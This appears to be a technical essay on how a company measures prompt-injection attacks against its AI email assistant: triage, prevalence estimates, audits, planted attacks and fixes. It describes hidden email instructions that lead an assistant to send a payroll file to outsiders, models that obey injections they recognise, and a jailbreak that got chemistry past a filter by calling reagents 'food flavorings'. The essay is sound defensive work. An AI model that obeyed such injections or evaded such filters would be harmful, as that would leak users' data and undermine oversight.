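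Grouping similar texts saves most of the reading time. Suppose the 5,090 flags reduce to 1,100 distinct texts in 160 groups. Reading up to three texts from each group takes at most 40 hours at five minutes each, compared with 424 hours for reading every flag. However, a wrong label then applies to the whole group. The software should highlight how texts in a group differ, so that an analyst notices when one copy of a harmless newsletter contains an extra instruction.

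**3. Reproduce the attack on the current version.** The analyst replays the input in an isolated copy of the assistant, ideally ten times or more, and records how often the attack succeeds. An attack that works 20% of the time will fail all ten replays about 11% of the time. If every replay fails, the analyst should try the version that was in use when the input was flagged. If the attack works there, that suggests a later change closed the weakness, perhaps by accident. If it works on neither version, the analyst should label it "not reproduced", since the replay may lack an earlier message that the attack relied on.

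**4. Record what happened at the time.** The replay shows what the attack can do, while the event record shows what it did.

| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The assistant read the instruction but took no step towards carrying it out | It summarised the email as usual |
| Partly successful | The assistant took at least one step, but something stopped it | It drafted the payroll message, and the employee cancelled |
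| Harmful | The attacker achieved at least part of the goal | The payroll file reached an outside address |

A warning from the assistant isn't enough to determine the outcome, because in six of Khodayari and colleagues' trials the model recognised the injection and still obeyed it. The criteria also need to separate attacks from ordinary failures. Abbasi and colleagues point out that AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents, counts an attack meant to block the user's task as successful whenever the task is unfinished, so an agent that failed for another reason could be counted as hijacked.

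Attacks that caused harm or that still work on the current version go to the top of the queue. A group of harmless newsletters can wait, but the analyst should save a few as test cases for false alarms.

### Attempts, attackers, techniques and successes

After triage, the company can count several things, and the counts may move in opposite directions. Here are invented results for two months:

| | May | June |
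|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attempts | 90 | 150 |
| Campaigns | 18 | 9 |
| Techniques | 6 | 7 |
| Partly successful or harmful attempts | 4 | 2 |

Attempts rose by two thirds because one campaign sent 110 copies of the same email. The number of campaigns halved, which suggests fewer active attackers, although one attacker can run several campaigns and two attackers' campaigns can look like one. One new technique appeared, and the engineers need to know about it even if an attacker used it only once. Successes fell from four to two, which is too small a change to draw conclusions from. The success rate fell from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the 110 crude copies account for much of that drop, so the assistant may be no safer than it was in May.

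In Khodayari and colleagues' web data, one template occurs 1,262 times, all on a single host (roughly, one website), while another occurs 1,023 times across 1,018 hosts. Counting injections makes the first template look more common, even though the second appears on about a thousand times as many hosts. The number of hosts doesn't show how many people are responsible either, since one hosting company could add the same text to all its customers' sites.

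New and existing attacks also need separate counts. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. A monthly scan that reported every page it found would mostly count old attacks. The email company would make the same mistake if it counted a message again each time the assistant reread an old thread.

Canale avoids a related confusion by distinguishing three units: the alert, the attack (which may cause several alerts) and the dossier, which contains all the alerts about one person or machine within 24 hours. If a reviewer closes one of three alerts about an attack, the other two can still expose it, so counting closed alerts overstates how many attacks the company has missed. Dossiers are the best unit for planning staff time because analysts open whole dossiers.

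None of these counts includes attacks that nobody noticed, and correcting the counts for the detector's errors requires estimating how many attacks went unnoticed.

### Reports from users, customers and paid researchers

The company also learns of attacks from people. An employee may forward a strange email, a customer may complain about a message from the assistant, or a security researcher may demonstrate a flaw for payment. These reports can reveal attacks that the guardrail never flagged, but their number depends heavily on who reports and why.

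Users report what they can see. Google found a prank injection on one website that makes the assistant tweet like a bird, which would probably prompt dozens of complaints, while an injection that quietly copies a file to an outsider might prompt none. Employees who have just had security training will report more, but someone who approved a dangerous action may not want to report it. Long forms discourage reporting, and Rao and colleagues' workshops left open how to reduce the burden that monitoring places on users. A "report this" button that automatically attaches the event record is probably the best option.

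Researchers who are paid to find flaws tend to look for the ones that earn rewards. Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, for example, pays outsiders who report flaws. A programme that pays more for severe flaws will attract dramatic demonstrations, and one that pays only the first person to report a flaw will provide little information about how many others have found it. Doubling the payments may increase the number of reports even if the system's security hasn't changed. A researcher's report also shows only that an attack can work, and isn't evidence that a criminal has tried it, so the company should add it to the count of techniques but not to the count of attempts.

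News coverage exaggerates the threat. A Google scan found a 32% rise in malicious web content, but SecurityWeek's headline described a rise in attacks (*Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*). AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, which the scan could not have shown. A security team that sets its priorities from headlines will prepare for the most frightening attacks rather than the most likely ones. Coverage can also lead employees to report emails they would have ignored a week earlier.

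The company should triage every report the same way it triages flags, and also record where the report came from and whether the guardrail had flagged the input. The most useful reports are of confirmed attacks that the guardrail didn't flag, because each is a known miss. But like Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, these attacks are not a random sample, so the company can't calculate the guardrail's miss rate from them.

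### How much analysts can read

Reading all 5,090 flags at five minutes each would take 424 hours, which is more than two and a half full-time analysts could cover, and many flags need longer. A thorough investigation took about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45, in Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey of security operations centres (the teams that watch for attacks on an organisation). At 75 minutes per flag, the email company would need about 40 analysts.

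Most security teams have no such slack. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a Prophet survey of 250 professionals, who said their teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average. Of those surveyed, 60% said that one of these alerts had later become a material incident. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated, and reports that analysts spend 80% to 90% of their time on false positives. Prophet sells software to security teams and a vendor sponsored the SANS paper, so both companies had an interest in portraying these teams as overloaded. The figures are also rough, as the gap between 28% and nearly half shows. But Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025) also found that false positives were the leading operational burden.

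Teams usually cope by ignoring low-severity alerts. The Hacker News (2026) describes an analysis of 25 million alerts in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts rated low-severity or informational. The article estimates that this means 54 missed threats a year for an organisation with 450,000 alerts. That estimate is correct only if about 5,400 of those alerts are real incidents, since the 1% is a share of incidents, not of all alerts. The 1% is still a good reason to read a random sample of low-scoring flags each month.

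Long runs of false flags also affect analysts' judgement. *REFINE* (2026) cites research showing that mental overload makes triage worse, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Analysts' criteria can shift over the months, which makes old and new labels hard to compare unless the company keeps dated versions of its written criteria. Accuracy is a useless measure of an analyst's work when precision is 1.8%, because an analyst who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98.2% of the time.

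Analysts can therefore catch more attacks with a less sensitive guardrail. Suppose analysts who rush through 5,090 flags recognise only half of the 90 attacks among them, or 45. The company then raises the threshold, and the guardrail flags 80 attacks and 1,000 harmless actions. With more time for each flag, analysts recognise 90% of those 80 attacks, or 72.

Canale judges detectors by the share of attacks they find before exceeding a fixed number of false positives a day. Simple pattern rules found 73% of the simulated attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. With a limit of 100 a day, they found 1%. A system that combined several weak signals about the same person or device found 49% with a limit of ten a day. When the simulated network grew tenfold and the limit stayed the same, the share found fell by half. The email company will face the same problem if use of the assistant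 grows faster than its security team.

Many teams now give part of this work to AI. In a survey with 444 responses, SANS (2026) found that 79% of security operations centres used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 practitioners, found that as they delegated more to language models, they worried less about false positives and more about attacks missed through over-reliance.

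Those misses are hard to find afterwards. In the earlier example, the second detector dismissed 4,500 harmless actions and 9 attacks. An analyst who checked 200 of them at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no attacks.

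## Estimating how many attacks went undetected

Suppose analysts at the email company read all 5,090 flags and correctly identify the 90 attacks among them. The guardrail also missed 10 attacks that month, but the company can't tell from the flags alone whether the number is 10, 100 or 1,000.

### Why the flagged cases can't answer the question

Hardly anyone checks the 994,910 actions that the guardrail did not flag. If the company calculates sensitivity from its confirmed attacks, it will conclude that the guardrail caught 90 out of 90 attacks, because analysts looked for attacks only among the actions it flagged.

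Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a correct label. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a company that made small loans. The company learned whether an applicant would repay only if its loan officers approved the application, so when they refused one, it couldn't tell whether an AI system that would have approved the loan was right. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medicine has the same problem, called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, chosen partly because they look ill, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong.

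When the guardrail blocks an email, the company also never sees whether the attack would have worked, because the assistant never acts on it. An analyst can replay blocked emails in an isolated copy of the assistant, but has to choose which ones. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show why some should be chosen at random. A statistical model can fill in the missing labels for rejected cases, but nobody can verify its labels unless reviewers check some of those cases.

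Some labels arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports how long a real fraud detection system took to block compromised cards. The system had blocked only 1% of them an hour after the first fraud on the card, and 30% after a day. It took between a week and ten days to block a large majority. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait between a decision and its correct label a "blind period".

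If the email company knew that 30% of its attacks were discovered within a day, it could estimate the total by dividing the first day's count by 0.3. However, it can measure delays only for attacks that somebody eventually discovers. A delay unrelated to the kind of attack merely makes the count out of date. But Prati and de Faria show that early labels are biased if some kinds of case are discovered sooner than others. For example, a noisy prank will be discovered long before a quiet theft.

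### Correcting the flag rate for the detector's errors

Epidemiologists have a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. Let *p* be the share of actions that the guardrail flags, *π* the prevalence of attacks, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. Flags come either from attacks or from harmless actions, so

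*p* = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*).

Collecting the terms in *π* gives *p* − *f* = (*s* − *f*)*π*, and therefore

*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The numerator subtracts the flags expected from false alarms alone, and the denominator accounts for the attacks that the guardrail misses. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails if *s* equals *f*. The guardrail then flags attacks and harmless actions equally often, so its flags carry no information about prevalence.

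For the email company, the flag rate is 0.50895% (5,090 flags in a million actions, before rounding). With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the formula gives

*π* = (0.0050895 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.0001,

or 0.01%, which is correct. However, the answer depends on knowing the false positive rate almost perfectly.

| False positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated attacks a month |
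|---|---|---|
| 0.49% | 0.021% | 212 |
| 0.50% | 0.010% | 100 |
| 0.51% | −0.001% | −12 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate corresponds to about 100 flags a month, which is more than real attacks produce. To measure the rate to within 0.01 points with 95% confidence, the company would need about 1.9 million correctly labelled harmless actions, or nearly two months of traffic. An error in the sensitivity matters far less. If the guardrail really caught 90% of attacks, the company would have to believe it caught only 45% for the estimate to double.

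Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the formula as it is usually applied to disease surveys because it often gives negative estimates and treats the test's error rates as known when they are themselves estimates. A company that replaced negative estimates with zero would hide the first problem without fixing it.

Correcting an estimate with error rates measured on different data can make it worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers, and scores each grader by its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. One grader scored 0.38 when marking one model's biology answers but only 0.09 when marking another's. In a simulated comparison of two models with a similar gap, applying one model's error rates to both gave an estimate further from the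 truth than making no correction. The email company's guardrail would score well on this measure, at 0.895, but a false positive rate taken from the vendor's test data could easily be wrong by far more than 0.01 points.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, suggest labeling a small sample in each new setting to check whether the old correction still holds. In their test, it held for three variants of a chatbot but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, so their method did not give that variant an absolute score. The sample has to resemble the traffic being assessed. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) warns that safe actions that raised no alarm may differ from safe actions that did.

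Prediction-powered inference is an alternative to Rogan–Gladen. It starts from the flag rate and subtracts the average difference between flags and correct labels in a random labelled sample, so it doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. But attacks are so rare that, with 3,000 labelled actions, its standard error at the email company would be 13 times the prevalence, or about 0.13 percentage points.

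It is better to have analysts read the flags, because the false alarms then drop out of the calculation. What remains is

total attacks = confirmed attacks / sensitivity.

The 90 confirmed attacks imply 100 in total if the sensitivity is 90%, 200 if it is 45%, and 1,000 if it is 9%. The company can't determine the sensitivity from the flags, so it has to find it another way.

### An automated check that caught about one defect in five

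*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured how much an automated check missed on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. Software generated test conversations with the agent, each with five to nine messages from a simulated customer. A language model graded each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. The model could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate then passed or failed the conversation.

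To compare the automated system with human review, a person read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls, and recorded a problem as systematic only if it recurred across conversations. In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of 9 systematic problems, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed every conversation, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The pooled catch rate across several batches was about 18%. "One in five" is only a rough figure because these batches overlap and count different things.

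Most of the misses happened even though the language model had noticed a problem. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the model filed 113 of them under brand tone because the form had no better category. The gate passed every conversation because its designers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the grades or the notes. A security team should therefore check that the problems a detector flags are included in the count before concluding that the detector can't detect them.

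The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct a reported rate of zero, like the gate's. If *p* is 0, the numerator is −*f*, so the estimate is zero or negative however many defects there are. A guardrail that flags nothing all month may therefore have faced no attacks or missed them all. A correction is possible only when the reported rate is above zero. For example, Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate failed 10% of conversations and caught about a fifth of defects, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending mostly on the gate's false positive rate.

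The study shows that an automated count can differ widely from what a careful reading finds, and that the count reveals little about the size of the gap. But its one-in-five figure isn't an estimate for security guardrails, because the study counted quality defects, such as an agent placing an order without clear confirmation, and its test conversations over-represented the kinds of problem that the gate handled worst.

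### What a clean audit sample can rule out

The most direct way to find missed attacks is to read some of the actions that the guardrail did not flag. Suppose the company picks 3,000 of them at random and analysts find no attacks.

If a share *x* of unflagged actions were attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of 3,000 would be (1 − *x*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *x* is about 0.1%, so a sample with no attacks gives an upper limit of about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. Among 994,910 unflagged actions, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 missed attacks a month, 100 times the true number. With 90 confirmed attacks, finding no attacks in the sample is compatible with any sensitivity from about 8% to 100%.

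Even if 10 attacks had gone undetected among the 994,910 actions, a random sample of 3,000 would have had only a 3% chance of including any of them. To rule out 10 or more missed attacks, the company would have to read about 258,000 actions and find no attacks. At five minutes per action, that would take 21,500 hours, compared with 250 hours for the original sample.

Meta faces the same problem on Facebook and Instagram, where it estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. According to Meta's *prevalence metric*, reviewers often find too few examples of the rarest violations to give an estimate, so the company publishes only an upper limit. For terrorist propaganda, Meta gives an example limit of 0.04%, or no more than 4 views in every 10,000. It warns that a small change in such a limit may not reflect any real change.

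The company should draw its sample from the whole month, because attacks tend to arrive in campaigns and a sample from one quiet day could miss a campaign. Prati and de Faria simulated cases that arrived in bursts and made up about 8% of all items. More than half of the stretches of 60 items in the simulation contained no cases. If the cases had arrived independently, fewer than 1% of such stretches would have contained none.

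Reviewers' mistakes matter more in an audit than in ordinary triage. If they wrongly label one harmless action in 1,000 as an attack, they will report three attacks in a sample of 3,000, which would again suggest about 1,000 missed attacks a month. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated evaluator appeared to have missed 74 jailbreaks. Reviewers who relabelled the responses without seeing the earlier verdicts decided that 16 weren't jailbreaks. A second person should therefore check every attack an audit finds, without knowing the first person's verdict.

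Human reviewers also miss problems. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. An audit with a single reader will therefore probably understate the number of missed attacks.

### Sampling the riskiest actions more heavily

The company can learn more from reading the same number of actions, 3,000, if it picks most of them from where missed attacks are likely to be. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged actions either scored just below the guardrail's threshold or sent something to a new outside recipient, and that 8 of the 10 missed attacks are among them. The company reads 2,500 of these 20,000 actions and 500 of the other unflagged actions.

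| Group of unflagged actions | Actions | Missed attacks (unknown to the company) | Actions read | Actions each reading represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 20,000 | 8 | 2,500 | 8 |
| All others | 974,910 | 2 | 500 | about 1,950 |

Analysts now have a 66% chance of finding at least one missed attack, up from 3%. The last column gives the weight for each action they read. If they find one attack in the higher-risk group, its weight is 8, so they estimate that the group contains 8 missed attacks. Without the weights, they would apply a rate of one attack per 3,000 actions read to all unflagged actions and estimate more than 330 missed attacks.

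*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) uses the same method to check software that classifies changes to security detection rules. It samples each group of items that the software passed over, measures the share of misses in the sample, and applies that share to the whole group.

The estimate of 8 is uncertain, since finding one attack among 2,500 readings is consistent with anything from 1 to about 40 missed attacks in the higher-risk group. The company also knows less about the other group than before. Finding no attacks in 500 readings is consistent with a rate as high as 0.6% there, which would mean more than 5,800 missed attacks. Finding one attack there would raise the estimate by 1,950. The company should therefore report the groups separately and keep a reasonable number of readings for the supposedly safe group, especially if attackers might have worked out what the company considers risky.

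### How Pinterest measures rare violations

Pinterest uses weighted sampling on a much larger scale. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy, in three stages:

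1. Software draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score ensures that even items that look safe can enter the sample.
2. A language model labels each sampled item, following a written policy that specialists have reviewed.
3. Software weights each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so that risky items don't count for more than their share of views.

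The risk score affects only which items the system samples, not how it labels them. If the safety models get worse, the estimate should become less precise but not biased. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the confidence interval widened by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

In production, weighting by risk produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as weighting by views alone. Pinterest doesn't publish the rates, so outsiders can't check its estimates. Dobi and colleagues also found that sampling risky items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In their simulation, using the unmodified risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score. A few items that had looked safe then carried very large weights, as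 the 1,950 would for the email company.

Using a language model cut Pinterest's labelling costs by more than 90%, but its false positives create the same problem as the guardrail's. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views, about half of the views it flags will be harmless. Missed violations have a smaller effect, since missing 10% of them lowers the estimate by only 10%. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the model's instructions to reduce false positives while still catching enough violations.

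Pinterest decides how many items people should check for the same reason. Measuring a small false positive rate takes many items that people have confirmed as harmless, so the number of harmless items needed determines how many checks to run. Pinterest selects the items with the same weighted method, because the model may make more mistakes on risky or popular content than on a convenient test set. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company is also starting to use AI in its prevalence measurements.

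Attacks make up far less than 0.1% of the email company's actions. A model that read all 994,910 unflagged actions and wrongly labelled 0.1% of them as attacks would report about 1,000 false attacks and at most 10 real ones. That count would be useless as an estimate, but analysts could check all of the roughly 1,000 reported actions in about 84 hours, a third of the time that the random sample took, and might find most of the missed attacks. They would still need to sample the actions that the model labelled harmless, because it may miss the same kinds of attack as the guardrail.

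### Planting known attacks

The company can also measure sensitivity by sending itself attacks. Suppose it plants 200 injections in ordinary-looking emails, giving each injection a harmless goal and a hidden identifier so that it isn't counted as a real attack. If the guardrail flags 180, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 93%. With 90 confirmed real attacks, the company would then estimate a total of between 96 and 106, a much narrower range than an audit can provide.

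That range is correct only if real attacks are as easy to catch as planted ones. Suppose half of the real attacks use an old technique that the guardrail catches 90% of the time, and half use a new one that it catches 10% of the time. The guardrail's true sensitivity is 50%, so the 90 confirmed attacks came from a total of 180. If all the planted attacks used the old technique, the company would still estimate a total of about 100, which is about 80 too few. Planting 20,000 attacks instead of 200 would narrow the range but wouldn't correct this error.

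Tests on published attacks have the same weakness. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of attacks against AI agents and tested them on another. None ranked the new attacks above harmless sessions more reliably than chance, though one of them was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the second collection alone. The researchers found that superficial features, such as fixed attack phrases, distinguished attacks from harmless sessions within each collection.

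Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real luggage, and many airports measure a security officer's performance by the share they spot. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a study in which 51 officers at a European airport rated 600 such images. Officers at that airport normally spotted 88% of the inserted threats, but the raters judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted in bags. If officers recognise fakes by their flaws, the 88% figure overstates the share of real threats they would spot.

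Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research showing that officers detect fewer threats when threats are rare, which is partly why airports insert false ones. If the email company plants attacks to test its employees or analysts, it may therefore make them more alert. This is a good reason to keep planting attacks, but the results will not show how well people performed before the company started.

The company should base its planted attacks on recently confirmed ones, including those that the guardrail missed. It should report the results separately for each technique, because an average over all the planted attacks depends on the mix of techniques the testers chose. Planted emails should also pass through the same mail server, filters and assistant as real ones, since a test that sends text straight to the guardrail will not reveal that some attachments never reach it.

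### Comparing what two detectors find

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) traces the method to work published in 1896 and 1930 and notes that researchers now also use it to estimate infectious disease and illicit drug use. For attacks, two detectors take the place of the two catches.

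Suppose the company adds a set of fixed rules that examine the assistant's outgoing actions. Analysts confirm 90 attacks among the guardrail's flags and 50 among the rules' flags, with 45 attacks in both groups. If the two detectors work independently, the guardrail's share of the attacks that the rules found is an estimate of its sensitivity. That share is 45 / 50, or 90%, so the estimated total is

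90 × 50 / 45 = 100.

The detectors found 95 different attacks between them, so about 5 escaped both. Statisticians usually prefer a version of the formula that adds one to each count, which reduces bias in small samples and avoids division by zero. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies it to two methods of searching for a type of betting market. They found 49 and 56 markets, 30 of them in common, which gives

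(50 × 57) / 31 − 1 ≈ 91,

with a 95% confidence interval from 78 to 104. The paper treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a real estimate, because two search methods that tend to find the same markets make the total too low.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions that the calculation requires. Both detectors must search the same fixed set of attacks, every attack must be equally easy to catch, catching an attack with one detector must not affect the chance of catching it with the other, and analysts must match the two lists correctly. The company can satisfy the first assumption by running both detectors over the same month, and the last by giving each attack an identifier. It must also count only confirmed attacks, since false alarms would distort all three numbers.

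The other two assumptions rarely hold, because most detectors catch crude attacks easily and struggle with disguised ones. In Yang's test of paired detectors, two language models each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions, and 5.2% escaped both. Each model therefore caught about 501 actions, about 471 of which the other also caught. From these counts, capture–recapture would estimate a total of 533 dangerous actions, which implies that about 2 escaped both models, but 29 actually did. The method works better with two detectors of different kinds, but it can't reveal a type of attack that neither can detect.

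The way the company connects its detectors can also make the result meaningless. If the rules examine only what the guardrail has flagged, every attack they find will be on both lists, and the formula will give an estimate of zero missed attacks. If the guardrail blocks an email before the assistant reads it, the assistant takes no action for the rules to examine. In the example above, the rules would then find only the 5 attacks that the guardrail missed. The two lists would share no attacks, and the add-one formula would give (91 × 6) / 1 − 1 = 545, more than five times the true total. For a fair comparison, the company has to give both detectors the same cases, for instance by replaying blocked emails in an isolated copy of the assistant and running the rules on what it does.

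When the estimates disagree, the difference can show which assumption is wrong. Suppose planted attacks suggest that the guardrail misses 10 attacks a month, but analysts find 5 among the 2,500 higher-risk actions they read. With a weight of 8, those 5 represent about 40 missed attacks in that group alone. The planted attacks were probably too easy to detect, and analysts can compare them with the 5 they found to see why.

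## Turning a confirmed failure into a fix

After the analyst confirmed the 31 hostile emails, the email company blocked the three domains they came from. That took minutes, but the attacker can register a fourth domain just as quickly, and the assistant would still follow the hidden instruction. Stopping the technique requires a broader fix, which takes longer and affects more harmless work.

### Five kinds of fix

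The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Fix | Time | What it stops | Evidence that justifies it | Cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rule, such as blocking a domain or phrase | Minutes to hours | One campaign or wording | One confirmed attack and a search of past traffic for harmless matches | Harmless emails that match the rule |
| Narrower permission | Hours to days | One kind of harm, however the attacker words the request | One confirmed attack with a severe outcome, and a count of harmless uses | Everyone who relied on the permission |
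| Changed prompt | Hours to days | Related attacks, but unreliably | Several reproduced variants and a test on ordinary tasks | Possible side effects on any task |
| Retrained guardrail | A day to weeks | A technique, including many unseen variants | Repeated misses that share a technique | Harmless inputs that resemble the attacks |
| Retrained model | Often weeks or longer | A weakness in how the model treats instructions | Failures that persist across wordings and products | Possible refusals or lost ability in every product |

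One confirmed attack is enough to justify a rule, because the company can check whether it matches harmless emails from last month before switching it on, and can switch it off just as quickly. Retraining is harder to undo and affects far more inputs, so it needs evidence that the failure goes beyond one email.

Narrowing a permission is often the best early fix. The assistant sends files to first-time outside recipients about 200 times a month. If the company removes that ability and employees send the files by hand, at two minutes each, they will spend under seven hours a month on it, and a hidden instruction can no longer make the assistant send the payroll file to a stranger. The company could require confirmation instead, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so many attacks would probably still get through.

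In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared three defences against six jailbreak techniques: rules that match text patterns, protective text added to each prompt, and a retrained guardrail. For each technique, they gave each defence one successful example and about 1,000 imitations written by a language model. Retraining the guardrail cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of unseen variants by 93.6%. The text-pattern rules also worked well against attacks of the same kind but lost much more of their effect against variants. Protective text was less effective overall, though it sometimes worked better against variants than against the original attacks. Every method led to more refusals of harmless requests, and retraining the guardrail added the fewest. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is more useful today than the percentages.

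Some guardrails apply a written policy, which a company can edit without retraining anything. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. A language model compares each request and reply with a list of what the agent is supposed to do. On a test with four example agents, the guardrail initially caught 83.3% of requests outside an agent's purpose. Uber's team read the errors and reworded the list once, which raised the figure to 93.5% without blocking more harmless requests. The test covers direct requests from users, so it doesn't show how well such a list would stop instructions hidden in an email.

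New examples won't help if the guardrail isn't given the information it needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got dangerous chemistry past Anthropic's guardrail by having the model call reagents "food flavorings". The classifier that screened replies wasn't given the request, so the reply looked harmless. Anthropic switched to a classifier that screens the request and reply together. Paid testers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. The rate roughly halved, but with so few vulnerabilities the difference could be due to chance.

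### From catalogue to defences at Google Workspace

A company doesn't have to choose a single fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google uses one newly discovered attack to improve several defences. The payroll attack would go through the process like this:

1. Catalogue the attack. Google's attacks come from its own testers, automated attack tools, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each one, check for duplicates, record its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

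2. Generate synthetic variants, which are new attacks that software derives from the original. A variant of the payroll attack might ask for a customer list, hide the instruction in an attachment, or pose as a notice from the IT department. Google uses some variants for training and keeps others for validation.

3. Change the rules. A central policy engine controls when the assistant must ask for confirmation, how it handles web links, and which tools it may use one after another. Google can also block a known text pattern this way while slower fixes are under way.

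4. Update the guardrails. Google retrains its classifiers on the variants and rewrites the instructions for guardrails that use a general language model.

5. Train the main model, Gemini, to ignore the hidden instruction. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes this as fine-tuning on successful injections from an automated attacker, with the correct response to the user's original request as the target.

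The last step benefits harmless users. If a guardrail blocks an email that contains an injection, the employee may get no summary, whereas a model that ignores the injection can still summarise the rest of the email.

Google then runs simulated attacks against products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence, to measure what it adds. Gavish reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell which of these defences contributes most. Other companies would still do well to work in the same order, because the rules can protect users before the slower training is finished.

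### Sangfor's self-evolving guardrail

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has automated most of the work of retraining a guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has produced most updates to Sangfor's commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters that screens requests and replies for jailbreaks and harmful content. A similar process could work for injections in emails, though this guardrail wasn't built for them.

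Two kinds of failure trigger an update. In the first, a known type of harmful request arrives in an unusual form, such as classical Chinese or a set of equations. Security staff learn of these techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. In the second, the request is worded normally but involves a type of harm the guardrail doesn't yet cover, as when a bank finds that its guardrail lets through requests for gambling advice.

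Customers report most of the new harms, but Sangfor also looks for them with a nearest-neighbour novelty score. Software converts each conversation into an embedding and finds the ten most similar conversations in the guardrail's training data. The score is the average cosine distance to those ten:

s(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10

A conversation on a familiar subject has close neighbours, so its score is low. Sangfor scores each training conversation against the others and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. If traffic resembles the training data, about 1% of it will still cross the threshold. At the email company, that would be about 100 of the 10,000 outside emails that arrive each day.

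Software therefore groups similar high-scoring conversations and sends staff only the groups with at least 30 conversations. Staff decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. Without this check, the Lisbon office's Portuguese emails might have become training examples of an attack. Human confirmation also makes it harder for an attacker to plant false examples. However, the minimum of 30 excludes small campaigns. The 31 hostile emails would barely have qualified, even if all of them had scored as novel.

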